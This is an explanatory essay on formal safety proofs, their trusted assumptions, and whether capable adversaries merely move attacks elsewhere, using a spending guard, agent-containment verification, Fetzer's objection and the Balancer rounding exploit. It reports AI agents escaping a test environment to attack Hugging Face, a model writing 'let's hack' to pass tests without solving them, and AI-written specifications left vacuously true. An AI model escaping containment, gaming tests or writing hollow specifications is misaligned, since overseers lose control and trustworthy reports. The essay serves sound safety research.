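# Do formal safety guarantees stop a capable adversary, or only move the attack elsewhere?

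## What does a formal safety guarantee promise, and who is the adversary?

A formal safety guarantee is a proof that a system, as described mathematically, never breaks a stated rule. The proof is written so that a computer can check it step by step. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, trace the use of proofs in building secure systems back at least five decades, above all for cryptographic protocols and critical software. More recently, researchers have proposed the same kind of guarantee for AI systems, but they disagree about how well such guarantees protect against a clever opponent. A proof rules out certain failures, but an opponent can look for others.

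### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a computer controls a lift. The building's owner wants nobody to get hurt, and decides that the lift must never move while its doors are open. An engineer who writes that rule mathematically has a *formal specification*, a statement of what a system must do or must never do. The engineer also needs a *system model*, a mathematical description of the controller. A very small model includes only whether the motor is running, whether the doors are open, and which steps the controller can take. The controller can start the motor only if the doors are shut, and can open the doors only if the motor is off. It can stop the motor or shut the doors at any time.

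The rule holds at the start, because the motor is off and the doors are shut. The rest of the proof shows that if the rule holds at any moment, it still holds after the next step. The motor can start only when the doors are shut, and the doors can open only when the motor is off, so neither step can break the rule. Stopping the motor or shutting the doors cannot break it either. The rule therefore always holds, whatever buttons people press and in whatever order. Logicians call a property an *invariant* if it is true at the start and no step can make it false.

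For a real controller, the argument runs to thousands of cases, and nobody should accept it on the engineer's word. The engineer writes the proof in a formal language and gives it to a *proof checker*, a program that accepts or rejects it. Lean, a widely used proof checker, dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Much of the code in such a program only helps users find proofs. Mistakes there do little damage because a small core called the *kernel* checks the finished proof. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university teaching text, describes this design as "untrusted proof search over a tiny trusted base". A checker is *sound* if everything it accepts is true of the model.

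The *trusted base* is everything the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the proof to apply. For the lift, it includes the sensor that reports whether the doors are shut, the relay that cuts the motor, and the kernel of the proof checker. Real systems have longer lists. *What the Proofs Assume* gives the list for seL4, a small program at the heart of an operating system and one of the best-known pieces of verified software. It includes about 340 lines of low-level code in the version for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as the model predicts and that nobody has tampered with. Someone deciding whether to trust the system can examine these few items instead of reading many thousands of lines of code.

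### A proof and a record of passed tests

An inspector could instead press the lift's buttons ten thousand times and note that it never moved with its doors open. That is good evidence about those ten thousand presses. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, set out exactly what is missing. Write Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) for "program *P*, running on input *x* for *s* steps, has broken the rule". Anyone can check a single case by running the program. Safety is the statement

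$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s),$$

which means that no input, after any number of steps, leads to a violation. The attacker needs the opposite, one pair *x* and *s* for which Viol is true. So a single working attack settles the question for the attacker, while no finite list of passed tests settles it for the defender unless the defender knows that the list is complete. (Logicians label statements about every case $\Pi_1$ and statements that some case exists $\Sigma_1$, hence the paper's title.)

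A better tester does not remove the difficulty. Kang and Kim prove that any computable method of proposing test inputs, however well trained, combined with any computable rule for when to stop, will report "no violation found" on infinitely many unsafe programs. Checking every state of a real computer is possible in principle because its memory is finite, but it is impractical because a machine with *n* bits of memory has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, and real machines have billions of bits.

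In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents escaped by chaining together several vulnerabilities that, as Kang and Kim point out, no test had covered.

Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI system then proved it correct for every possible input. Such proofs are not always possible. An unsafe program has no proof of safety, and some safe programs have none in a given system of logic. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system that will contain an AI agent so that a proof of its safety exists before anyone switches it on.

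### From an accepted proof to an avoided harm

The owner of the lift never wanted a theorem. What the owner wanted was for nobody to get hurt, and getting from "the checker accepted the proof" to that takes four links:

1. The accepted file is a real proof.
2. The system model meets the specification.
3. The running system behaves as the model does.
4. Meeting the specification prevents the harm.

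The proof supplies only the second link, between model and specification, so the lift can still fail in at least three ways. A bug in the checker could let through a proof that skips a case in which the motor starts with the doors open. The other two failures can happen even when the theorem is true. A coin could jam the door sensor so that it reports shut doors when they are open. This is a *model gap*, meaning that the real system can do something that the model cannot. Or the lift, with its sensor working and its doors shut, could drop four floors and stop dead, injuring its passengers without violating its specification, because nobody wrote a rule about speed. This is a *specification gap*, meaning harm that the specification does not forbid.

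Kang and Kim give nearly the same list, but they split the question of whether the accepted file is a real proof into two requirements: the checker must accept only valid derivations, and the logic behind it must be free of contradictions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a sceptical talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the layers from desired properties through specification and implementation to physical reality, and describes the gap between each as a substantial difficulty. Systems engineers have long used two questions to cover part of this. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" A proof about a model does much to answer the first question but does not address the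 second.

People outside the field tend to think a safety proof guarantees more than it does. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 pages on Google that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explains that the proofs don't guarantee this. They compare the assumptions behind a proof to the fine print of an insurance policy. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal methods, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

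### Guaranteed safe AI

The lift's specification mentions only motors and doors. But when an AI system gives medical advice or runs a laboratory, the harm it does falls on people and things that no description of the software includes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a guarantee with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what its designers are unsure of. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The strongest certificate is a proof for all inputs, but the proposal also allows weaker results, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier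 can establish that the system or its output satisfies the specification.

Critics doubt that anyone can model the physical and social world well enough for this. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), current methods also cannot give strong assurance about how the most capable systems behave. Work on the approach continues. In its *safeguarded ai programme thesis v2*, the British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked at the time of the proposal, aims for quantitative guarantees for what AI systems produce, including code, chip designs and scientific models.

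### Three kinds of adversary

"Secure" has no definite meaning until someone says against whom. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three senses: a system may withstand the attacks that actually occur over some period, every possible attack, or every attack that an opponent with stated powers could make. A security proof establishes the third, but non-experts usually take it for the second. An *adversary* is any agent that searches for a way to cause the harm a safeguard is meant to prevent, and for AI systems there are three to distinguish.

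The familiar adversary is an outsider who supplies inputs, such as a hacker who sends a malformed message or a user who words a request to get round a chatbot's restrictions. Casper and colleagues cite a competition that turned up more than 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI products. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and that users got past its precautions within a day. They argue from this case that an adversary may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, unless a strong guarantee rules such inputs out. The lift's proof deals with this adversary completely, as long as he only presses buttons.

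Unlike a lift, an AI agent may have plans of its own, and then the adversary is the guarded system itself, which picks its next action from inside the safeguard. Weak versions of this already occur. Casper and colleagues report that AI systems finding loopholes in evaluations has become a leading concern for the people who design them, and they describe one system that wrote "let's hack" while finding solutions that passed its programming tests without solving the problems. A proof that covers every action its formal model allows holds whatever the motive behind the action. *subversion resistance for free from formal verification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that proving a system correct in all possible executions also blocks deliberate subversion.

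The adversary may also be the author of a certificate who wants it accepted even though it is false, such as a contractor who gets paid when the checker accepts it or an AI system whose training rewards acceptance. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest, possibly mistaken proof attempts from malicious ones, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For high-risk cases, with "unaligned AI" among its examples, it recommends that a trusted person write down the theorem separately and that a tool build the submitted proof inside a sandbox, re-check it outside, and confirm that it proves that theorem. However, a release note in The Lean Language Reference records a kernel flaw that a malicious author could exploit even under this procedure, the strictest one described.

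These roles can overlap. An AI system that writes a program, proves it safe and then runs inside it would be both the guarded system and the author of the certificate.

### The objection, and two versions of it

In March 2011 someone on LessWrong asked, *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* The reply was that a machine built to maximise some quantity will treat any rule that restricts it as an obstacle, and that a sufficiently smart one will find a way past. People make the same complaint about laws and oversight bodies. A capable agent can look for cases a statute leaves out, or learn what an inspector never checks, and it can keep looking for longer than the people who drafted the rules.

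Within the model, proofs escape the complaint. If no sequence of steps leads to a lift moving with its doors open, no adversary can find one, however intelligent. But an agent that cannot violate the theorem can still attack the sensor. The objection therefore becomes a claim about *relocation*, the shift of an attack from what a proof covers to what it assumes. This claim has a weak version and a strong one.

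Supporters of formal methods accept the weak claim, that attacks move, and some advertise it. According to *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, another LessWrong post, an attacker facing a proved system may still exploit the gap between the world and the specification, but no longer the gap between the specification and the implementation. In a 2009 explanation of the seL4 proofs for a general audience, quoted by Murray and van Oorschot, Gerwin Klein called it "definitely a big deal" that the proof takes 7,500 lines of code out of consideration and that an attacker would have to look for a weakness in the assumptions.

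The strong claim, that attacks *only* move and the defender gains nothing, needs much more support. It holds only if the remaining routes are no harder for the attacker than the closed one and no easier for the defender to guard. Whether that is true of the lift depends on how well the door sensor is protected. If anyone can reach the sensor with a coin, proving the controller correct has helped the owner very little. If the sensor is behind a locked panel, the saboteur has to break the lock, and the owner knows where to put a camera.

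Kang and Kim accept the weak claim and reject the strong one. Before the proof, the defender relies on a claim that is new for each system and supported only by tests. Afterwards, the defender relies on the checker, the logic, the definitions and how well the model matches the machine. The first three can be reused in many proofs, so many people have reason to examine them. Kang and Kim think this is a very valuable exchange. But the match between model and machine has to be established again for each system, and it is the part that an adversary can probe directly once the system is running.

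## Why does a proof hold whatever the system intends, and what does it assume?

An example small enough to prove in full shows why the adversary's motives make no difference to a proof.

### A spending guard

Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a laboratory, and a small program, the guard, sits between the agent and the bank. The guard stores one number, *s*, the total it has approved so far, which starts at 0. The agent requests a payment *r*, a non-negative whole number. If *s* + *r* is at most 100, the guard approves the payment and adds *r* to *s*. Otherwise it refuses and leaves *s* alone. The total after the request is therefore

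$$s' = \begin{cases} s + r & \text{if } s + r \le 100,\\ s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The specification is that *s* never exceeds 100. An engineer can prove this invariant by induction, as with the lift's rule. At the start, *s* is 0. Now suppose *s* is at most 100 just before some request. There are two cases.

- If *s* + *r* ≤ 100, the guard approves. The new total is *s* + *r*, which is at most 100 because the guard has just checked exactly that.
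- If *s* + *r* > 100, the guard refuses. The total is still *s*, which was at most 100 already.

Either way, the total is at most 100 after the request. So it is at most 100 after the first request, therefore after the second, and so on for as long as the guard runs.

If the agent asks for 60, 50, 40 and 1, the guard approves the 60, refuses the 50, approves the 40 and refuses the 1. The guard would give the same four answers whether the agent had planned the sequence or chosen it at random.

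The agent appears in the proof only as the number *r*, and the two cases cover every value *r* can have. The proof therefore holds whatever the agent's reasons for choosing *r*, and whether or not it has read the guard's code. It also holds if the agent bases each request on everything that has happened so far, because the argument starts from any total up to 100 and any request. More intelligence would change which requests the agent makes, but no request can push *s* above 100.

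If the laboratory relied instead on evidence that the agent does not want to overspend, it would need new evidence for every new version. The guard's proof stays valid when the laboratory switches to a cleverer agent.

### What a better search changes

When a system has no proof, the attacker's skill matters a great deal. Kang and Kim describe an AI attack as a loop in which a statistical model, the *proposer*, suggests candidate exploits and a mechanical check runs each one to see whether it works. An AI system that looks for mathematical proofs runs the same loop with candidate proofs and a proof checker. In both cases one success, which logicians call a *witness*, is enough.

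One might hope that a good enough proposer would make its own failures informative. If a model trained on every known exploit finds nothing, perhaps there is nothing to find. The earlier result, that any such search clears infinitely many unsafe programs if it has to stop, dashes this hope. It is one case of Kang and Kim's *proposer independence* theorem. Let *a* be a problem, such as a program to attack, and *w* a candidate answer. Let *R*(*a*, *w*) be a test that always finishes, and let *Y* be the set of problems for which some candidate passes. The loop tries a limited number of candidates, answers "yes" at the first success and "no" if all of them fail. They prove three things about it:

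1. Every "yes" is correct.
2. If no procedure can decide membership of *Y*, the loop answers "no" on infinitely many problems that do have an answer.
3. If the loop has no limit and its proposer eventually tries every candidate, it finds an answer whenever one exists and otherwise runs for ever.

The second result has a short proof. Suppose a loop gave a wrong "no" on only finitely many problems. Someone could list those problems in a table and have the loop check it first. The patched loop would then decide *Y*, which contradicts the assumption that nothing can. The proof's only assumption about the proposer is that a computer can run it, so the proof applies equally to a program that tries candidates in alphabetical order and to the best model anyone will ever train. A better proposer changes the order in which the loop tries candidates, but not which ones work.

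Better proposers are still a danger to anyone defending an unproved system because, as Kang and Kim accept, they find more of the existing exploits for the same money. The result also doesn't show how common the wrong answers are, or whether they affect the kinds of program that people run. For some restricted classes of program, engineers know how far a search has to go before a "no" is reliable.

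Kang and Kim apply the same reasoning to sandboxes. A sandbox monitors a program and blocks whatever its policy forbids, which works only if the program has no way out that bypasses the sandbox. Its owner has to assume that no such exit exists, but does not have to assume that the program is safe. Similarly, the spending guard limits the agent's spending only if the bank refuses payments that bypass the guard.

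### Attacks that nobody listed

Attackers often take over a program by *code injection*, which means supplying input that the machine runs as instructions. In a buffer overflow, the input is longer than the memory set aside for it and spills into neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite code. In SQL injection, the database runs part of the input as commands. In return-oriented programming, attackers chain together fragments of the program's existing code without adding any of their own. New variants keep appearing, so a specification that listed them all would soon be out of date.

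Researchers in formal methods argue that a specification doesn't need to list attacks for a proof to rule them out. If a specification forbids at least one thing a program could do, an attacker who could run arbitrary code could do that thing. A proof that the program never does it on any input therefore shows that no input lets an attacker run arbitrary code. For example, the specification for an internet service that adds positive numbers might require only that its answers be positive. It contains nothing about memory or injected code, but an attacker who controlled the service could make it return zero, so a proof that the service meets the specification rules out the takeover.

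The argument is valid, but it only covers an attacker who gains complete control, which almost any specification rules out. An attacker with partial control may never need the forbidden behaviour, so only an exact specification rules out tampering. Suppose a bug in the guard resets *s* to 0 whenever a request has a certain odd label. The agent could spend 100, reset the total and spend another 100. Since *s* never exceeds 100, an engineer could still prove the specification for this faulty guard. A stronger specification could require all the payments ever approved to add up to at most 100. The proof would then fail and expose the bug. Similarly, the adding service could meet its specification while returning wrong sums forever, as long as they were positive.

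What a proof rules out also depends on the model's level of detail. If the model contains lists of numbers but no memory addresses, it cannot represent a buffer overflow, so the proof is no evidence that the compiled program is free of them. Either the proof has to extend down to the machine code, or its users have to trust the compiler. If the specification covers only a program's answers, secrets can also leak through the time it takes to respond. When a trained neural network does the specified job itself, there is usually no proof.

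### An AI system that can request anything

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the guard's method to software that people already use to build AI agents. This software, called an *agentic framework*, is the layer that carries out an AI system's chosen actions on files, tools and networks. The proof is about the framework and does not examine the AI system. It treats the AI system as a procedure with no contents that may return any value of a fixed type called Action, just as the guard's proof allows any *r*.

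In each step, the framework receives an action *a* in state *s*, produces a *boundary event* *e*, which is the effect it lets through, and moves to state *s*′. If it refuses the action, the event has no effect. The safety policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) that every step must meet. The theorem needs two proofs. The first shows that a simplified model of the framework always meets the policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives. The second shows that a detailed model *refines* the simplified one. This means that the two models start in matching states, every detailed step has a matching simplified step for the same action, and the detailed step meets the policy whenever the simplified one does.

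If both hold, every step of every run of the detailed model meets the policy, whichever AI system chooses the actions. The proof is again by induction over the steps of the run. Moon and Varshney checked it in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their proofs.

They tried the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy allows the agent to read files only inside its assigned folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Two commercial AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, explored the code and wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny then checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

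The theorem covers the formal model. To apply it to a deployed system, Moon and Varshney add a condition called *effect exclusivity*: everything the agent can do to the outside world must pass through the modelled interface. They must also trust the policy itself, the match between model events and real effects, Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of code that turns the AI system's raw output into a value of type Action. The theorem does not cover timing, concurrency or hardware, and they recommend an ordinary sandbox underneath as a second layer.

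The policy can only cover actions, events and states. It can stop an agent from reading a file, but not from lying about what the file contains. The guarantee also weakens as the interface widens, so the framework's designer has to decide in advance what an agent may ever do.

Moon and Varshney conclude that a more capable AI system cannot defeat the verified layer through the modelled boundary, and this follows from the theorem. They add that the remaining condition, that the running code matches the specification, does not weaken as AI systems improve. Whether the code matches does not depend on the AI system's capability, but a more capable system is more likely to find any mismatch that exists.

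### Proofs from an untrusted author

An AI system that sends requests to the guard might also write the guard and supply the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people could rely on that proof without trusting the system that wrote it. However intelligent a system becomes, they write, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood". Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one may take enormous ingenuity. They give the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose proof verifier is only 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

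Their plan builds on *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it meets the rules, and the computer runs it only if a checker verifies the proof. Under the plan, an AI system may write the program and the proof but never the checker.

Their claim about falsehoods is correct as long as the axioms contain no contradictions, since anything follows from a contradiction. But instead of proving a falsehood, a dishonest author could get a faulty checker to accept something that isn't a proof.

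Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may well find. They infer this from the fact that a computer has finitely many states and from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying some axioms has a proof from those axioms.

If no safety proof exists for a finite machine, then an exploit does exist. Showing this doesn't require the completeness theorem, because a complete list of the states a safe machine can reach is itself a proof. But that list could be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find a proof does not show that an exploit exists. The inference fails for programs with unlimited memory, because some of them never misbehave and yet have no safety proof from the chosen axioms. For these programs, the completeness theorem yields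 only an artificial structure in which a "violation" occurs after a number of steps that is not an ordinary whole number, and no attacker can run a program for that long.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

No checker can certify every safe program and no unsafe ones. This follows from Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will run forever without reaching a given point. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the result to a gatekeeper that must approve or refuse programs written by an AI assistant. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and then opens a safe if the computation finishes. This program keeps the safe shut exactly when the computation runs forever. The checker would therefore identify every computation that never ends, which Turing proved impossible. Unsafe programs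 are easier to identify, because a gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program until the safe opens.

A short, clear program can be impossible to certify with present knowledge. Pérez-Acle's example goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe is sure to stay shut only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong, but that result was almost inevitable, since mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

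Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given sound checker will fail to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would be unsafe and the checker wrong. So if the checker is sound, no such certificate exists and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple checkers by adding about 940 characters.

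Programs like these are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle's sound methods certified as safe 98.2 per cent of all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple machine language. In a sample of 2.2 million longer random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught every unsafe program that Pérez-Acle could identify. The difficulty comes from programs written to defeat the checker, which is what an AI system would write if it wanted to get something past a gatekeeper.

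The theorems show that every checking method misses some safe programs, but a particular program can still be proved safe, as the two-case proof does for the spending guard. The theorems also don't rule out a gatekeeper that rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do its job if there is a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, works this way. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

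*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion than its theorem supports. It measures a string's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above some level of complexity. The theorem shows only that no verifier can prove the statement "this behaviour is compliant and its complexity exceeds *n*" once *n* is large enough. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the second half of that statement is already unprovable by itself, so the theorem sets no limit on proving compliance. The guard is a counterexample to the paper's conclusion, because a record of a million random requests is extremely complex in this sense, yet the induction proof certifies that the guard kept to its limit throughout.

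*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the still broader claim that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. The guard is a counterexample to this as a claim about systems in general. The claim may be true of machines with general intelligence in unpredictable surroundings, but the support for that is expert doubt rather than a theorem. One of these experts, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, worries that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. His worry is about whether the proof's model is accurate, which theorems about computation don't address.

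### Four things a proof cannot supply for itself

The guard's proof is valid, but the laboratory could still lose its money if any one of Kang and Kim's four conditions fails.

The proof checker must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof. Like safety, this is a claim about every run of a program. Lean's developers fixed several bugs in its kernel, the program that checks its proofs, in 2026. Defenders can check each proof again with an independent program, prove the checker correct in another system, or keep it small enough for people to read. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, John McCarthy (1989) considered whether this leads to an endless chain of verifiers for verifiers. He answered that the verifier is a single program and so may deserve a great deal of human effort, and that its bugs are unlikely to make it wrongly certify itself. That may be true of accidental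 bugs, but an adversary would search for a bug that does make the verifier wrongly certify itself.

The axioms and rules behind the proof must also be *consistent* (free of contradictions). Kang and Kim show that consistency is enough to ensure that a proved safety claim is true. Suppose the axioms proved that a program is safe, but some input *x*₀ breaks the rule after *s*₀ steps. Anyone can confirm that violation by running the program, and the run can be written as a proof in any theory that includes basic arithmetic. The theory would then prove both that the program is safe and that it isn't, which is impossible in a consistent theory.

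Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but we then have to trust that theory. In practice, consistency is the least worrying of the four conditions, because mathematicians have studied such assumptions for a century.

The definitions have to capture what people mean by safety. The guard's proof never used the fact that *r* is non-negative, so it would still hold if the laboratory recorded refunds as negative requests. An agent could then spend 100, receive a refund of 50 and spend another 50. It would have paid out 150 with *s* at 100, and whether this breaks the limit depends on whether the laboratory meant to limit total payments or spending net of refunds.

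Moon and Varshney found a worse case in their own experiments. Their method starts from a template of safety properties, and the template had no suitable place for the sensitive effects of one test agent. When the AI model writing the specification had access to the agent's code, it left the nearest field empty. The safety condition applied to every entry in that field, so with no entries it was automatically true. The specification passed all three of their quality checks and Dafny accepted the proof, but nothing guarded those effects.

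Finally, the model must match the deployed system. The guard's proof uses whole numbers, which have no upper limit. Suppose a programmer stores the result of the addition in eight bits, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. When *s* is 100 and the agent requests 200, the sum should be 300, but the machine wraps round and produces 44. Because 44 is less than 100, the guard approves the payment. The theorem is still true of whole numbers, but it doesn't cover the eight-bit arithmetic the machine performed.

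Kang and Kim point out that no derivation inside the theory can reveal a mismatch between the model and the machine, so somebody has to compare the two. They argue that AI agents were able to escape from a test environment in July 2026 because the deployed system could do something that its testers' model of it could not.

### Fetzer's objection

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer used the problem of fit to argue against the whole project of verifying programs. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. People can reason about logical structures with certainty, but they can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

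In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Barwise reviews the furious response to Fetzer, whose main target was the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare. Hoare had written that the text of a program reveals all the consequences of executing it "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Barwise left the words "in any given environment" out of Hoare's claim, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to restore them. Barwise replied that this settled nothing, because "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

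In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying he had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, another pioneer of the field, had in substance made that promise. He also distinguished conclusive verification, which applies only to abstractions, from the verification of machines, which is never conclusive. The straw man charge was not entirely fair, since in the same year McCarthy, defending program verification, described its goal as eliminating the need to test a program on cases.

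Other critics questioned the size of the gap. According to Barwise, Bevier, Smith and Young argued that verification can reach down to individual logic gates, where the physical gate differs very little from its mathematical description. They argued that anyone who rejected verification over so small a difference would have to reject physics too. They wanted accurate predictions from verification, not certainty. John Dobson and Brian Randell blamed both sides. They said that the field had oversold its results, and that Fetzer had taken a proof to explain why a program works when it is only evidence that it does.

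Much later, Ladkin (2019) gave a purely logical reply in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Ladkin's argument is that some specifications are true of everything, and a one-step proof shows that any real program meets them. This refutes the bare statement that verification is impossible, but it relies on a specification that rules nothing out, so it does not answer Fetzer's worry about useful specifications.

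Paulson (2025) replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against people who want to abandon testing altogether. Gerwin Klein told him that the seL4 team still tests code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations outside the proof, speed, and whether the kernel's interface is the one its users wanted. Paulson also reports that researchers who tested C compilers found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a largely verified compiler. As far as he knows, the bugs people find in such systems are not in the verified code.

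Barwise agrees with Fetzer about the limits of proof but rejects his pessimism. A theorem about a model applies to the real thing to the extent that the model fits, as in every use of mathematics in science. Engineers build computers and understand them well, so their models of computers are better than most. Barwise worries more about models of the people and surroundings that a computer deals with.

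McCarthy illustrates the difference with a program that directs landings at an airport. Whether the program clears a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway is a mathematical question about the program. Safe landings also depend on pilots, radios and sensors, so determining whether the planes land safely would take a theory of all of those.

Barwise asks only that a model fit "in normal circumstances", which is a sensible standard when the danger is an accident. The eight-bit guard could work for years with honest buyers, because they have no reason to request more than the whole budget, but an agent looking for a way past the guard might try such a request on the first day.

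## Can an attacker obey the specification and still do the harm?

Suppose the laboratory changes its spending guard to keep a separate total for each account, with a limit of 100 per account. The specification is now *s*<sub>*a*</sub> ≤ 100 for every account *a*, and the same two-case induction proves it. The agent opens a second account and spends 100 from each. The laboratory is 200 poorer, but the theorem is still true, because neither account went over its limit.

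The harm comes from a specification gap. The laboratory wanted to limit a buyer but wrote a rule about accounts. The guard has no bug and matches its model, and the proof checker correctly accepted the proof. The laboratory could instead cap total spending across all accounts. But if ten people buy supplies and each may spend 100, it needs a rule about people, and the guard can't identify the person behind an account.

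### The Balancer theft

Balancer is a currency exchange made of programs that run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Users put digital tokens into shared pools and receive shares in return. Anyone can then swap one of a pool's tokens for another at a price set by a formula. In 2022 a verification company examined one family of pools in Balancer's second version. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists the two properties that the company proved:

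- The shares that users hold never add up to more than the total number of shares issued.
- Nobody can create new shares without a matching increase in the pool's assets.

On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer pools on nine blockchain networks. Trail of Bits, a security firm that had reviewed Balancer's code, gives that figure in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total at over $125 million, including losses at projects that had copied the code, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

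The attackers exploited a rounding error. When a trader asks for an amount of a token, the pool multiplies it by an exchange rate to convert it into a common unit, then works out what the trader must pay. The pool calculates in whole numbers, and the code always rounded the converted amount down. In one attack transaction described by Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, the attacker asked for 17 units at a rate of about 1.058. The exact product is about 17.99, but the code rounded it down to 17, so the attacker received almost 18 units' worth and paid for 17.

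The rounding always loses less than one unit, and many tokens divide into a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) units, so the loss is negligible in an ordinary trade. In a 17-unit trade, however, it can be about 5.5 per cent of the value, so the attackers first had to make the pool tiny. They could do this because Balancer lets a trader make a series of swaps and settle only the net result at the end, which allowed them to swap shares they didn't own for nearly all of a pool's tokens.

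Once the balances were down to about 100,000 units or less, the attackers repeated a cycle of three swaps. The first set up a tiny balance, often 18 units. The second took out 17 of them at the wrong price, and the third restored the balances so the cycle could start again. Each cycle lowered the pool's value under the formula, which lowered the price of a share. At the end, the attackers used the lower price to buy back the shares they owed and kept the difference.

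Neither of the proved properties covers price. If badly priced trades drain a pool's assets from 1,000 to 500, users still hold all 1,000 issued shares and nobody has created new ones, so both properties hold even though every shareholder has lost half their money.

Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the error:

- Swapping one token for another and back again never leaves the trader with more than at the start.
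- No operation by a user lowers the value of a share.

Those properties might not have been enough with the model that Certora used in 2022. Certora explains that simplifying the pool's arithmetic made the proofs easier but can also hide small rounding errors that build up. Even the right property could therefore have passed when checked against that model.

People had noticed the rounding years earlier. A comment in the code read, "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". An earlier version also stated that there was no error unless later code replaced the function that supplied the conversion factors. Brener and colleagues recount that developers replaced that function in July 2021 and made the same change that September in the type of pool the attackers later drained.

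Trail of Bits reported the rounding problem in October 2021 while reviewing a different type of Balancer pool from the one attackers later drained. It couldn't establish whether anyone could exploit the rounding in that pool, so it recorded the severity as undetermined and recommended more testing. In September 2022 it reviewed the type of pool that was later drained, but the arithmetic library was explicitly out of scope. Four firms reviewed parts of Balancer's second version, each with a different scope.

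Human intervention recovered some of the stolen money. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), a study of emergency powers in blockchain systems, describes how a committee at StakeWise, whose tokens were among those stolen, recovered $20.7 million by destroying the tokens in the attacker's wallet and issuing replacements to an account it controlled.

### The proof and the Wi-Fi attack

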